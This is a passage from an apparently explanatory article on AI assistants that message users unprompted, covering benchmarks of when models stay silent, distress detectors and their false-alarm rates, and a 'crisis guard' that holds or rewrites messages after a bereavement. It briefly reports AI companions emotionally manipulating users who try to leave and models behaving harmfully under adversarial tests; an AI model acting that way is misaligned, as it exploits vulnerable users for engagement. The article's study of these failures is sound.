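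It is also safer to send nothing unless the model issues an explicit request to send a particular text, as OpenClaw's notification tool requires. By contrast, dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on in the same study, wakes a model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the output contains the marker NO_ACTION. If the model decides to stay silent but omits the marker, its private reasoning could be sent to the user as a message.

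Yang's design includes an optional contact deadline. The model may choose silence at every wake-up until the deadline, after which code rejects any plan without a message. Yang added this because a model that kept choosing silence would never start a conversation again. Quiet hours, rate limits and the user's permissions still apply, but a temporary restriction only postpones the message.

This overrides the interruption rule just when silence may be the right choice. With the first set of values, an exercise message with a 10% chance of being welcome has an expected value of −1.3, yet after the deadline the assistant would have to send it or another message. The deadline can also force a message at a bad time. If it passes while a user has paused contact during a week in hospital, the assistant must write as soon as the pause ends, whatever state the user is in.

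A deadline for sending a message makes sense for some people. Someone who lives alone may want a message every day and find silence worrying. Silence then has a negative value, so the rule itself favours writing. Yang rightly leaves the choice to the user, but developers who copy the idea should keep the deadline off by default. A milder version would require the model to decide by the deadline whether to write and to log its reason, while still allowing silence.

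### How well models stay silent

Two recent benchmarks test parts of this decision. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds 200 artificial users from pooled and anonymised social media histories at Meta and gives each one a chatbot history, a calendar and private messages. In its tests of proactive behaviour, an agent can look through a user's data up to a certain moment but receives no request, so it has to work out whether there is a reason to message the user.

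In some tests, the agent has no reason to send a message and should stay silent. In others, the data include a recent sensitive event, such as a miscarriage or a job loss, that the agent should not bring up. In a third kind, the user is about to make a mistake, and the agent should point it out. For example, the user asks about trains to Newark, New Jersey, but their calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York.

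| Model and setup | Silent when there is no reason to write | Silent about a sensitive event | Handles a possible mistake correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, full history in context | 47.2% | 49.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.5% | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history in context | 85.2% | 61.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79.1% | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 89.4% | 60.9% | 10.4% |

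Even at the lowest of these rates, an assistant with a half-hourly heartbeat would be a nuisance. If the rates held at all 48 wake-ups in an uneventful day, Opus 4.8 would send about 5 needless messages and GPT-5.5 in Codex about 28. These are rough upper estimates, because a real assistant would see its earlier messages and probably send fewer. They still suggest that a rate limit in code is worth having with any of these models.

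GPT-5.5 was more talkative than the other models but no better at noticing things worth mentioning. When a close friend's message had gone unanswered and the agent should have pointed this out, GPT-5.5 scored between 32% and 44% in its four setups, while the Gemini and Claude models scored between 53% and 56%. GPT-5.5 was therefore worse at telling situations that call for a message from those that don't, which a lower threshold for writing alone would not explain.

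The Gemini and Claude models did much worse with a sensitive event than with an ordinary idle moment, probably because a recent bereavement looks like a good reason to get in touch. Sometimes it is, but the benchmark always counts silence as correct, so it gives no credit for a tactful message that the user would have appreciated. Jiang and colleagues invented the sensitive events because the original data contained none. The test also covers only messages that the agent thinks of itself, so an assistant could pass by never mentioning the death of the running partner, yet still send the scheduled encouragement to go for a run.

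Newer models, such as those Li tested in LIMBO, may do better. But a model also needs to know what the particular user wants, which the second benchmark tests. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four simulated users whose preferences are drawn from characters in two television comedies, with the names changed so that models can't recognise them. Each user has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, set separately for work and private life. One of these, "Proactive Outreach", sets whether the assistant should stay silent ("Low") or make contact ("High") when something relevant happens. The agent has to learn all the preferences from the user's reactions over 99 sessions covering four simulated months.

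Agents learned very little. Across all 14 preferences, an agent without any memory of the sessions chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three systems that search stored memories for relevant passages reached about 50%. The best system, which kept its notes in a file that the model read in full each time, reached 59.2%. These are averages, so the results for outreach alone could be better or worse.

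One case shows how the searches failed. A simulated user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted at work, and every memory system stored the objection. When a similar situation came up, one of the search systems found the earlier reminder but not the objection, and the other two found only unrelated details of past work. All three agents chose to message the user again. The agent with the file saw the objection and stayed silent.

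Agents with the file often applied a user's work preferences to private life, or the reverse. When the two sets of preferences differed, these agents got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory. Someone who objects to reminders at the office might therefore stop getting them at home.

When Li and colleagues gave the model the correct setting, it chose correctly at least 96% of the time. This supports storing a user's refusal with the task it applies to instead of in general memory. If code checks a rule such as "no exercise messages before noon" before every run, the assistant doesn't have to search its memory for it. The study used only four simulated users, but a search that misses a stored objection would fail with real people too.

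### Who gains from the message

The calculation so far counts only benefits and costs to the user. A company that runs an assistant also gains when people come back to it, because active users renew subscriptions or see advertisements. If the company counts each message as worth 1 point to itself, the threshold for sending the exercise message falls from 29% to 14%. At 2 points, the threshold falls to zero, and every message with any chance of being welcome looks worth sending.

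The evidence that this happens in personal assistants is indirect. *A Life of Its Own* cites work by De Freitas and colleagues (2025) on AI companions that respond with emotional manipulation when a user tries to leave. That work concerns the end of a conversation, but the motive for keeping someone talking would also apply to starting one. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, which shows official concern but isn't a finding.

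The choice of tests in *PersonaMem-v3* may also reflect commercial motives. Most of its lead institutions have academic interests, but one is Meta's recommendation group, and several of the messages the benchmark counts as correct would take users back to social media. In one test, the agent should tell the user about a close friend's post that they haven't engaged with yet. Many people would want to know about the post, but a social network would also want them to see it, so a high score can't show whether the assistant is serving the user or the company. The benchmark does penalise needless messages and repeated topics, which a company interested only in engagement would have little reason to measure.

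Companies also have a reason to limit unprompted messages. If Siegler is right that people switch off an assistant that contacts them too often, a company that sends far too many messages will lose customers. But this works only when users are annoyed enough to leave. It does little to protect a lonely person who answers every message and whom the company would count as highly satisfied.

A New York bill, S9051B, would prohibit AI companions from giving users under 18 "unprompted emotion-based questions or content" that go beyond a direct response to a prompt, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. It would also prohibit simulated companionship for these users, as well as designs that put engagement ahead of a companion's safety guardrails. Providers could offer such features only after using a permitted method to establish that the user isn't a minor. When the firm wrote about the bill,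 it had passed both houses and was on its way to the governor.

According to the firm, the bill targets the content of a message, not its timing. "Your run is at 10" contains nothing emotional, while "I've been worried about you, are you feeling low?" seems to be what the legislators had in mind. A ban on unprompted emotional questions would apply to that second message even if it were a sincere response to signs of distress.

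Another clause could affect ordinary reminders. It would bar a companion from using information about a minor's health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would rule out reminding a minor to take medication they mentioned in January. The bill makes exceptions for customer service, employee productivity, and efficiency in research or technical assistance, but a general personal assistant doesn't clearly fit any of them. Whether it counts as a companion may depend on how it behaves. There is a good argument that an assistant that only pays bills and sends reminders is not a companion, but the argument is weaker if it also messages a fifteen-year-old to say that it missed them.

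## Detecting that a user may be in distress

The Saturday encouragement to go for a run could hurt a user whose running partner died on Thursday, and the assistant can prevent this only if it has some sign of what happened. The user might open a chat that morning and write about the funeral, but if no chat is open when the assistant decides at 10 am whether to send the encouragement, it has only older evidence.

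That evidence can be wrong in either direction. A user who sounded cheerful on Wednesday may have had terrible news since, and someone who wrote at 2 am that they couldn't cope may feel better after a night's sleep. In a chat, the assistant could ask, but before sending an unprompted message it has to judge from the evidence it already has. The user's silence adds little to that evidence, because someone who hasn't written since Thursday may be grieving, on holiday or busy at work, or may have nothing to ask.

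Nearly all the detectors that researchers have tested use text from a conversation. They will probably do worse when the latest text is several days old.

### What the assistant can look at

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead | What the assistant has to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request to be left alone | The user wants fewer messages | Its scope and duration may be unclear | Only the request |
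| A stated event, such as a death or a job loss | Why certain messages could hurt | People react differently, and for different lengths of time | The user's remark, or their email and calendar if they never mentioned it |
| Recent conversation | The user's mood, and sometimes an explicit risk | Jokes, fiction and other people's problems can look like distress | Everything the user has written lately |
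| A change in behaviour | Something is different | Most changes have harmless causes | Weeks of records about the user's habits |

A request to be left alone is the easiest sign to act on because the assistant doesn't have to infer anything. If a user writes "No messages this week, please", the assistant should obey whatever the reason, even though the request doesn't prove distress. It may need to ask whether the request includes medicine reminders.

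When a user mentions an event, the assistant can add a note to the tasks it affects, just as it can add one to the rent task when the user mentions leaving the flat. But the assistant can't learn from the note how the user feels. Some people would want to go for a run that morning, while others would still find the suggestion painful a year later.

Conversation can reveal more, but people often mention serious things indirectly. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the example of a girl who is doing her homework on volcanoes with a chatbot. Partway through, she adds that she has a sore arm, because her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. People also seem to reveal deeply personal things rarely. In real conversations with AI companions collected for *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), they did so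 in response to good support in only 2.28% of turns.

Changes in behaviour are the weakest signal. *Significant Other AI* (2025) proposes that a companion track how often a user sends distressed messages late at night, avoids things or overworks, and check in before a difficult period. It gives no measurements to support this design. Late-night activity can also come from shift work, jet lag or a new baby. Mood scores can miss a problem when a user seems unusually well. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) tested an AI companion on simulated users, one of whom had eight days of abnormally high energy. The basic system did not intervene because this user's scores overlapped with those of a user who was happily absorbed in their work.

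### The privacy cost of looking

To learn about a death the user never mentioned in chat, the assistant would have to search their email and calendar for signs of grief. Most people connect those accounts so that the assistant can arrange meetings, not assess their state of mind. Tracking behaviour is even more intrusive, because the assistant has to record the habits of every user, nearly all of whom are fine, to notice a change in a few.

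The conclusion that a user may be in distress is also sensitive. A stored note that someone may be suicidal could leak in a data breach or appear in a reply that someone else reads. If users learn that certain remarks trigger alerts, some may stop confiding in the assistant. Egal and Taskin point out that looking for disclosures by children conflicts with US and European laws that protect children's data. Liu, Chai and colleagues include "No Surveillance" among the things they expect of a good AI companion.

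A developer can limit this drawback by running the check only before messages that could hurt the user, relying first on what the user has told the assistant directly, and storing a short note that expires instead of the original text. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

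OpenAI built these summaries for replies in chat, but they would suit unprompted messages well because they give the assistant evidence from earlier conversations when the user has written nothing new. In its own tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a false note about a user's mental state could affect how the assistant treats that user until the note expires. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so the death of a running partner probably wouldn't produce one.

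### Filters that check the assistant's own words

Many AI products have safety filters, but most of these don't assess the user's state. Egal and Taskin examined the category definitions in 17 safety filters, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 described the model's output and 25 the user's intent. Only 15 concerned the user's condition or the effect on the user, and 10 of those were about harm caused by the AI system itself. A filter that checks only the message would allow "It's a lovely morning for a run" on the day of the funeral, because the sentence breaks no rule about output.

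*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more specialised system that takes the conversation into account. It consists of a test for AI companions and a filter trained on the failures that the test exposed. The test covers 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including self-harm content, manipulation, control and disregard for the user. For each kind, the researchers generated 100 imaginary users, each with a matching companion and situation. One model plays the user and tries to provoke the harmful behaviour. The model under test plays the companion and is not told what is being tested. A third model judges the result.

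On average, the ten tested models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues. Across all lengths, the rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. In 84% of the seven-turn dialogues that went wrong, the companion's first reply was still acceptable, so a test of single replies would have missed most of these failures. Because the simulated users were pushing for a bad reply, the rates don't describe ordinary use.

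The filter, CompanionGuard, takes the conversation so far and the companion's latest reply as input, classifies the reply as safe or unsafe, and labels the kind of harm in unsafe replies. To train it, Liao and colleagues cut each failed dialogue at the first harmful reply and, where the dialogue had begun safely, used the part before that reply as a safe example.

The CompanionGuard filter correctly judged whether a reply was safe in 73.5% of 857 test examples. Labelling every reply unsafe would have scored 61.6%, because most of the examples were harmful. The published scores imply that the filter caught about 74% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. It scored 68 out of 100 at identifying the kind of harm, compared with 37 for the best of the other filters. But it scored only 24 on "disregard", which is probably the closest category to a cheerful message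 sent to a grieving user.

CompanionGuard could catch the exercise message only if it received the conversation about the death. Even then, it would assess the message rather than estimate how the user is doing. The dialogues were synthetic, had at most seven turns, and were labeled by a model, so CompanionGuard's accuracy with months of real history is unknown.

### Keywords, classifiers and the model's own judgement

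An assistant can check for signs of distress using a list of words, a separate classifier or the model that runs the assistant. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review of mental healthcare, found that 21 of 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection as a barrier, though this count doesn't show how often detection fails.

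Keyword rules need little computing power, are easy to inspect, and can run on the user's device. But they flag "this deadline is killing me" and miss "I don't see the point of any of it". In *SLIP & ETHICS*, keywords caught 40% of the suicidal thoughts that one simulated user in crisis expressed, while a model instructed to tag such passages caught all of them. Keywords also raised false alarms in languages that build long words from many parts, because the letters of a crisis term can appear inside an unrelated word.

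A separate classifier is a model used only to detect risk. Developers can test it on its own, and it doesn't depend on the main model following its instructions. The usual measures are *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter from the health company Verily with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-stage detector at the digital health company Sword Health. The first stage reads each message and everything before it. If it raises an alarm, a slower reasoning model checks whether the user was speaking metaphorically or describing something in the past. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis,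 Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A language model judged the conversations, and clinicians checked its judgments.

| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's general filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 42% | 99.9% |
| NVIDIA's general filter | The same messages | 76% | 76% |
| Verily's crisis filter | The same messages | 99% | 99.2% |
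| OpenAI's general filter | 794 messages written by people | 88% | 90% |
| Verily's crisis filter | The same messages | 98% | 86% |
| Sword Health's two-stage detector | 662 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |
| Language model judging Ash | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |

The results depend heavily on the test. Verily's filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless messages in the company's own dataset, but 14% in the outside one. The company's harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis, while those in the outside dataset were related to mental health. OpenAI's filter did badly on the simulated messages partly because they included types of crisis, such as neglect, that it doesn't cover. Verily and Sword Health employees led the tests of their own products, and most of the researchers who audited Ash work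 for the company that makes it.

None of these systems targets ordinary grief. Verily's categories are abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a similar list of six types of crisis. A detector could score perfectly on either list and still let through the exercise message after a friend's death.

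Indirect language is difficult for every method. In Verily's dataset, 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, which real users often don't. One Ash user explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested whether three language models and a combination of them could detect emotional distress after a conflict in conversations with AI companions. Their alarms were mostly correct, but they found between 33% and 78% of the cases, depending on the model and the prompt. All these rates are multiples of one ninth, so the test probably contained only about nine cases.

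The assistant's own model has an advantage over a separate classifier because it already has the conversation in its context. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the separate classifier had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The judge also picked out 456 conversations that the classifier had flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the cases found.

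But Ash is built for mental health, and general chatbots may detect less. Egal and Taskin gave six consumer chatbots five invented messages modelled on how children disclose harm. All six recognised abuse when the user described it happening to a named friend. When the user was the one being harmed and mentioned it only in passing, none clearly recognised it. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that child interviewers recommend. The test was small, and Egal and Taskin scored the responses themselves.

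Relying on the assistant's model alone to detect distress is also risky because the same model writes the message, and a prompt that asks for cheerful encouragement may bias it towards cheerfulness. It is safer to ask a separate model, or the same model in a separate call, one narrow question about the user before the assistant writes anything.

*Crisis Gate*, the documentation of an open-source chatbot, describes a check for distress that runs before the chatbot does anything else. A language model reads each message and recent history and assigns a level: 0 for safe, 1 for ambiguous, 2 for clear self-harm or 3 for imminent danger. Code then chooses the next step from the level alone. Levels 2 and 3 always trigger the crisis response and level 1 triggers a question about safety, even if the model's output recommends something else. If the model call fails, the program retries or reports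 an error, and never falls back on keyword matching. It logs each crisis without the user's identity, even in incognito mode, and normally keeps the log for 90 days.

This gate runs when a message arrives, so an assistant that starts conversations itself would also need a check before it sends a message. One option is to store the level from each incoming message with a date, then read the stored level just before sending an unprompted message. The assistant should treat a missing or old level as "unknown", not "safe".

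Evidence on long conversations is mixed. Areias and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in conversations of 19 turns or more. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By May 2026, however, it had improved safe responses in such conversations by another 50% on tests it had designed to be hard, so the earlier models had clearly still been failing in some cases. All these results come from single conversations, but a personal assistant may have to connect a remark from March with a reminder in June.

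### How many alarms are correct

How often an alarm is right depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity and on how common the problem is, which is hard to establish.

The most widely cited estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This leaves out people who only hint at such thoughts or don't mention them, and it doesn't cover bereavement or ordinary misery. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. It said these were initial estimates and might change materially. In a May 2026 post, OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no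 new rate.

Other definitions give very different numbers. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It classified 0.21% as real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% as touching on mental health at all. About a third of the flagged conversations in a validation sample were not about mental health, so the 4.90% figure is probably somewhat too high.

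Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million users once, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in distress.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alarm | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are correct, or about 12%. The detector also misses 150 people in distress. It wrongly flags 1% of the users who are fine, but there are so many of these users that they account for most of the alarms.

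The Ash audit found the same effect in real data. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians identified 6 that involved suicide or self-harm. The judge flagged all 6, but it also flagged 5 harmless conversations, so only 6 of its 11 alarms were correct despite a specificity of 99.2%. That share was higher than in the example because 1% of the conversations involved a real risk, compared with 0.15% of the example's users.

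Weak signals are especially unreliable when few users are in distress. If 0.15% of users were in distress, and three days of silence were three times as common among them as among everyone else, a silent user's chance of being in distress would still be only about 0.45%.

False alarms also add up because an assistant checks repeatedly. If it sends three unprompted messages a day and runs the detector before each, it runs the detector 21 times a week. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 19% of users who are fine would trigger at least one in a given week. The real figure would be lower, because successive checks mostly read the same text.

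Looking for a wider range of problems makes alarms more accurate, because more users have at least one of them. If 5% of users were having a seriously bad week for any reason, about 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But 90% sensitivity is optimistic for something as vague as a bad week.

### Different thresholds for different responses

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the alarm. Under the illustrative values used earlier, the exercise message is not worth sending once the chance of serious harm reaches about 6%. If the message would seriously hurt anyone in distress, that chance is 12% after an alarm, so the assistant should withhold the message. Without an alarm, the chance is far below 6%, so the assistant can send it. Each of the 9,985 people flagged by mistake misses one suggestion to go for a run, which most of them won't notice.

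If the assistant phoned a relative after each alarm, the same false alarms would do far more damage. It would wrongly tell thousands of people that a family member might be suicidal, and some of those relatives might be the cause of the user's distress.

Requiring at least half of such calls to be justified is still a low standard. If 0.15% of users are affected, a detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.86% to meet it. OpenAI's general filter exceeded that specificity on Verily's simulated messages, but it caught only 42% of the crises. At the same 0.15% rate, about 39% of its alarms would be correct. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to operate without a person checking them.

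One detector can serve both purposes if it produces a score or a level instead of a yes or no. A low score could be enough to hold back the exercise message, while contacting another person would require a very high score and human review. Holding back the medicine reminder requires a higher score than holding back the exercise message, because a user in distress may depend on the reminder more than usual.

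## Holding, changing or sending messages during a crisis

Suppose the example user's partner dies on Tuesday 23 March. That evening the user mentions the death in one line of chat, asks the assistant to cancel a dinner booking, and then writes nothing more. Over the next ten days the assistant is due to send a medicine reminder every morning, encourage the user to go for a run on Saturday, suggest planning something for the partner's birthday on Monday, and pay the rent on Thursday. All four tasks are still in the task record, with valid permissions and correct times.

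The *crisis guard* checks each outgoing unprompted message against signs that the user is in distress, and can stop, change or redirect the message.

Automated messages hurt bereaved people long before assistants used language models. In December 2014 Facebook promoted a feature called Year in Review by showing people a photo from their own year, surrounded by drawings of a party. It showed Eric Meyer, a web designer, a photo of his daughter Rebecca, who had died of brain cancer that June on her sixth birthday. In a blog post, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, he wrote that nobody had meant to hurt him and that the code worked well for most people. The feature's product manager apologised. Meyer suggested that Facebook show no photo until a person asked to see one, and that it let people who declined the feature say whether they wanted to be offered it again. Those are good rules for anything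 optional, but an assistant can't wait for the user to ask for a medicine reminder each morning.

### From a finished message to a decision

The guard checks a message after the model writes it and before it reaches the user. It has to check the text, not only the type of task, because a harmless task can produce a hurtful sentence. For example, a model with details of the user's household in memory might write "Time for your tablet, and enjoy the weekend, you two!"

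The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The worker does the run-time check and looks for a stored hold. If a hold covers the task, the worker stops there and doesn't call the model.
2. The model writes the message.
3. The guard reads the text, the purpose of the task and the latest evidence about the user's state, including how old that evidence is.
4. It sorts the message according to what the user loses if it doesn't arrive and how much it could hurt if it does.
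5. It chooses to send the message, rewrite it, hold it, or hand the matter over to a person.
6. Code carries out the choice and logs it. A rewritten message goes through the guard once more. If it fails again, code uses a fixed text from the task record or holds the message.
7. Just before delivery, code checks whether the user has written again or a new hold has appeared. If so, the guard starts over.

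The assistant can do much of the sorting in January, when the user sets up the tasks, by asking which messages the user relies on and storing the answer with each task. In March, the guard's model then only has to judge whether the text or the task itself relates to the loss.

The rewriting step needs tight limits. The guard may shorten a message, remove a greeting or fall back on the fixed text, but it shouldn't add condolences. The evidence about the user may be wrong, and it would be terrible to send "I'm so sorry about your partner" to someone whose partner is alive. Even when the evidence is right, sympathy attached to a medication reminder every morning would soon become hard to bear.

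The guard also has to be part of the code that sends messages. If it were attached only to a heartbeat's reply, for example, it would miss any email that the model sends through a tool. Notifications that an app has already scheduled on the phone can also bypass the guard, because they appear even without a connection.

### The four tasks after the partner's death

| Task | What the guard does | What the user receives |
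| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Rewrites the reminder | The dose and the date in plain words, with no greeting |
| Rent | Lets the payment go ahead and keeps the routine confirmation in the app | Nothing, unless the payment fails |
| Exercise | Holds the encouragement | Nothing |
| Partner's birthday | Holds the reminder until the user decides what to do with the task | Nothing |

The simplest alternative is a switch that stops everything. It would rightly stop the exercise message and the birthday reminder, but it would also stop medication reminders. Someone who is hardly sleeping or eating is more likely than usual to forget a tablet, and the partner may have been the person who noticed missed doses. If the assistant stops its reminders without telling the user, the user may assume that it is still keeping track.

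Using the earlier illustrative values, suppose that grief raises the medicine reminder's benefit from 40 to 60, because a missed dose is more likely, and its harm from 2 to 10, because any interruption is harder to bear. The threshold for sending it rises only from about 5% to about 14% (10/70), still far below the 91% for an exercise message that could do serious harm.

Rent is mostly an operation, and the user still needs somewhere to live after a partner dies. But the death can interfere with the payment, for instance if the partner used to pay half. If the bank refuses the payment, the user has to know, so the guard should let a short factual message through. The assistant can also draft an email asking the landlord for more time, but it shouldn't send the email on its own, because that would tell another person about the death.

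The birthday task has lost its original purpose, but the assistant shouldn't delete it. Some people want to mark the day, perhaps by visiting a grave or calling the partner's parents. Only the user can decide whether to keep it, and this week is a bad time to ask.

The medicine reminder becomes much harder to judge if the user has written that they want to die. Holding the reminder could cause them to miss treatment, but sending it draws their attention to a supply of medicine. An assistant has no basis for choosing between these risks, so it should hand over to a person, ideally under a plan that the user made with a doctor beforehand.

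### What a hold contains

A *hold* is a stored instruction to withhold certain messages from a user until a stated condition is met. The guard sets two of them here:

| Field | Exercise | Partner's birthday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it withholds | Encouragement and other optional messages | Anything about the birthday |
| Reason | Death of partner, stated by the user on 23 March | The same |
| Review date | 6 April | None |
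| What ends it | The user asks for the messages again | The user keeps, changes or deletes the task |
| What happens to messages already due | Code drops them | Code drops the message but keeps the task |

The holds belong in the same database as the task queue. A worker can then read a task and its holds in a single transaction, and a restart that restores one also restores the other. If the holds were in a separate file or in the model's context, a restart after a crash could restore the Saturday message without the instruction to withhold it.

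When the app holds messages because of something the user said, only the user should be able to lift the hold. The model that writes the messages shouldn't be able to, because it may take one cheerful reply as a sign that everything is fine. A button marked "Start these again" is clearer than anything the model could infer from conversation. The app should also list current holds, each with a neutral label such as "Exercise messages paused since 23 March", so that the user can find them but someone glancing at the screen learns little.

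How long a hold should last depends on why the guard set it. If the user asked for a quiet week, the hold lasts a week. If the guard inferred distress from the tone of a few messages, two days may be enough, since most such alarms are false and a new sign of distress can renew the hold. After a death, no fixed period suits everybody, so a review date shouldn't release messages automatically. On 6 April the assistant can wait until the user next starts a conversation and, if the moment is suitable, ask once whether they want the exercise messages back. It shouldn't ask by notification, because that would be another unprompted message about exercise, which the hold was meant to prevent.

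An automatic end date can lift a hold too soon. The birthday reminder repeats every year, so a hold that expired after six months would let it through next March.

When a hold ends, the assistant should drop messages that no longer matter, as it would after quiet hours. It can put those the user still needs, such as a letter about the lease, in a single list for the user to open when they choose.

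### If the guard fails

The guard may time out, lose its connection to the model or be unable to read the holds. A safeguard *fails open* if it lets everything through when it breaks, and *fails closed* if it blocks everything. Each setting is wrong for some of the four tasks.

| Message | If the guard doesn't work | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine reminder | Send the fixed text from the task record | The user relies on it, and the wording is already known to be plain |
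| Notice of a failed rent payment | Send a fixed text | The user may need to act within days |
| Exercise encouragement | Drop it | The user loses very little |
| Birthday reminder | Hold it and try again every few hours | The date is a week away, so there is time |
| A question about how the user is feeling | Don't send it | A badly judged one could hurt, and nobody is waiting for it |

The fixed text should contain nothing written by the model and no personal details except the dose. This text is harmless on any day, so an app can store it on the phone in advance, and it will still appear if the assistant is offline. The exercise message should never be stored there, because a later hold could not stop it.

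An assistant that drops optional messages whenever its guard breaks can go quiet for weeks without anyone noticing. The guard therefore needs its own outside monitor, as the scheduler does. If the birthday reminder is still waiting after a day, the assistant should tell the user, without naming the task, that a fault is delaying some messages and that the delayed messages are visible in the app.

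### Whether the assistant should ask how the user is

So far, the guard applies only to messages that were already due. Designers may also want the assistant to get in touch after a death, as a kind friend would.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of AI so far. It examined whether an assistant with a memory gives suitable support in the weeks after a crisis. The researchers built 1,584 simulated users from chatbot histories donated by 22 people, varying each person's tone and knowledge of health. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant running on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. In two versions, the user described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an anxiety crisis halfway through, then either never mentioned it again or came back to it up to three times. A control version had no crisis. The study ran 14,256 simulations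 in total.

To judge timing, the researchers placed the user in one of four stages of recovery: in acute crisis, settling, open to next steps, or rebuilding. They divided the assistant's advice into immediate calming, connecting the user to continuing support, and long-term care. Advice was *premature* if it ran ahead of the user's stage and the user hadn't invited it, such as a long-term plan for someone who was still overwhelmed. It was *lagging* if it fell behind the user's stage, such as breathing exercises for someone ready to look for a therapist. Three clinicians helped define which kinds of support a good response needed.

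| Measure | What it is a share of | User never returned to the crisis | User returned to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned advice | All turns with advice | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Premature advice | All turns with advice | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Lagging advice | Turns with advice when the user was open or rebuilding | 19.0% to 41.6%, depending on the crisis | 16.7% to 25.8% |
| Omission of support that clinicians expected | Sessions after the crisis | 59.3% to 82.7% | 30.8% to 66.8% |

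Only 1.8% of sessions contained advice that the clinicians considered unproductive, and 68.9% contained at least one thing they recommended. The assistant would therefore have easily passed a test for harmful sentences. The steps it most often omitted were following up with the user and planning what to do next.

Those omissions seem to support checking in, but their high rate among users who never mentioned the crisis again is hard to interpret, because an assistant could have scored badly for respecting their silence. The assistant also replied only in sessions that the user had started, so the study didn't test unprompted contact. Min and colleagues leave open whether check-ins would reduce the risk of a relapse or act as unwanted reminders, and they warn against treating their results as a case for more intervention by default.

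The results on timing are a reason for caution. Outside the acute moments, 7.4% of advice in crisis conversations was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. The rate was highest, at 18.4%, when the user returned to the crisis but was making no progress. An assistant that checks in on a timer would often reach people in that state, and would have less information than an assistant replying to a message. The study tested one assistant model, with another model playing the user and language models doing most of the grading, and it did not measure anyone's wellbeing.

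### What happened when people reached out

The best evidence of effects on real people comes from trials in which health workers made the contact. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom published the classic trial in 2001. It involved 843 people who had been in hospital in a depressive or suicidal state and had refused further treatment. About half, chosen at random, received short letters at least four times a year for five years, and the others received none. The letters expressed concern, asked for nothing and said that the person was welcome to write back. Fewer people in the letter group died by suicide in the first two years, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference then shrank and was gone by the fourteenth year.

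This is encouraging for simple, undemanding contact. But the letters came from a staff member who had met the patient in hospital, and someone read the replies. An assistant can copy the wording, but its messages wouldn't show that a person took the trouble to write. Its user also hasn't necessarily been suicidal, and may already get many messages from friends.

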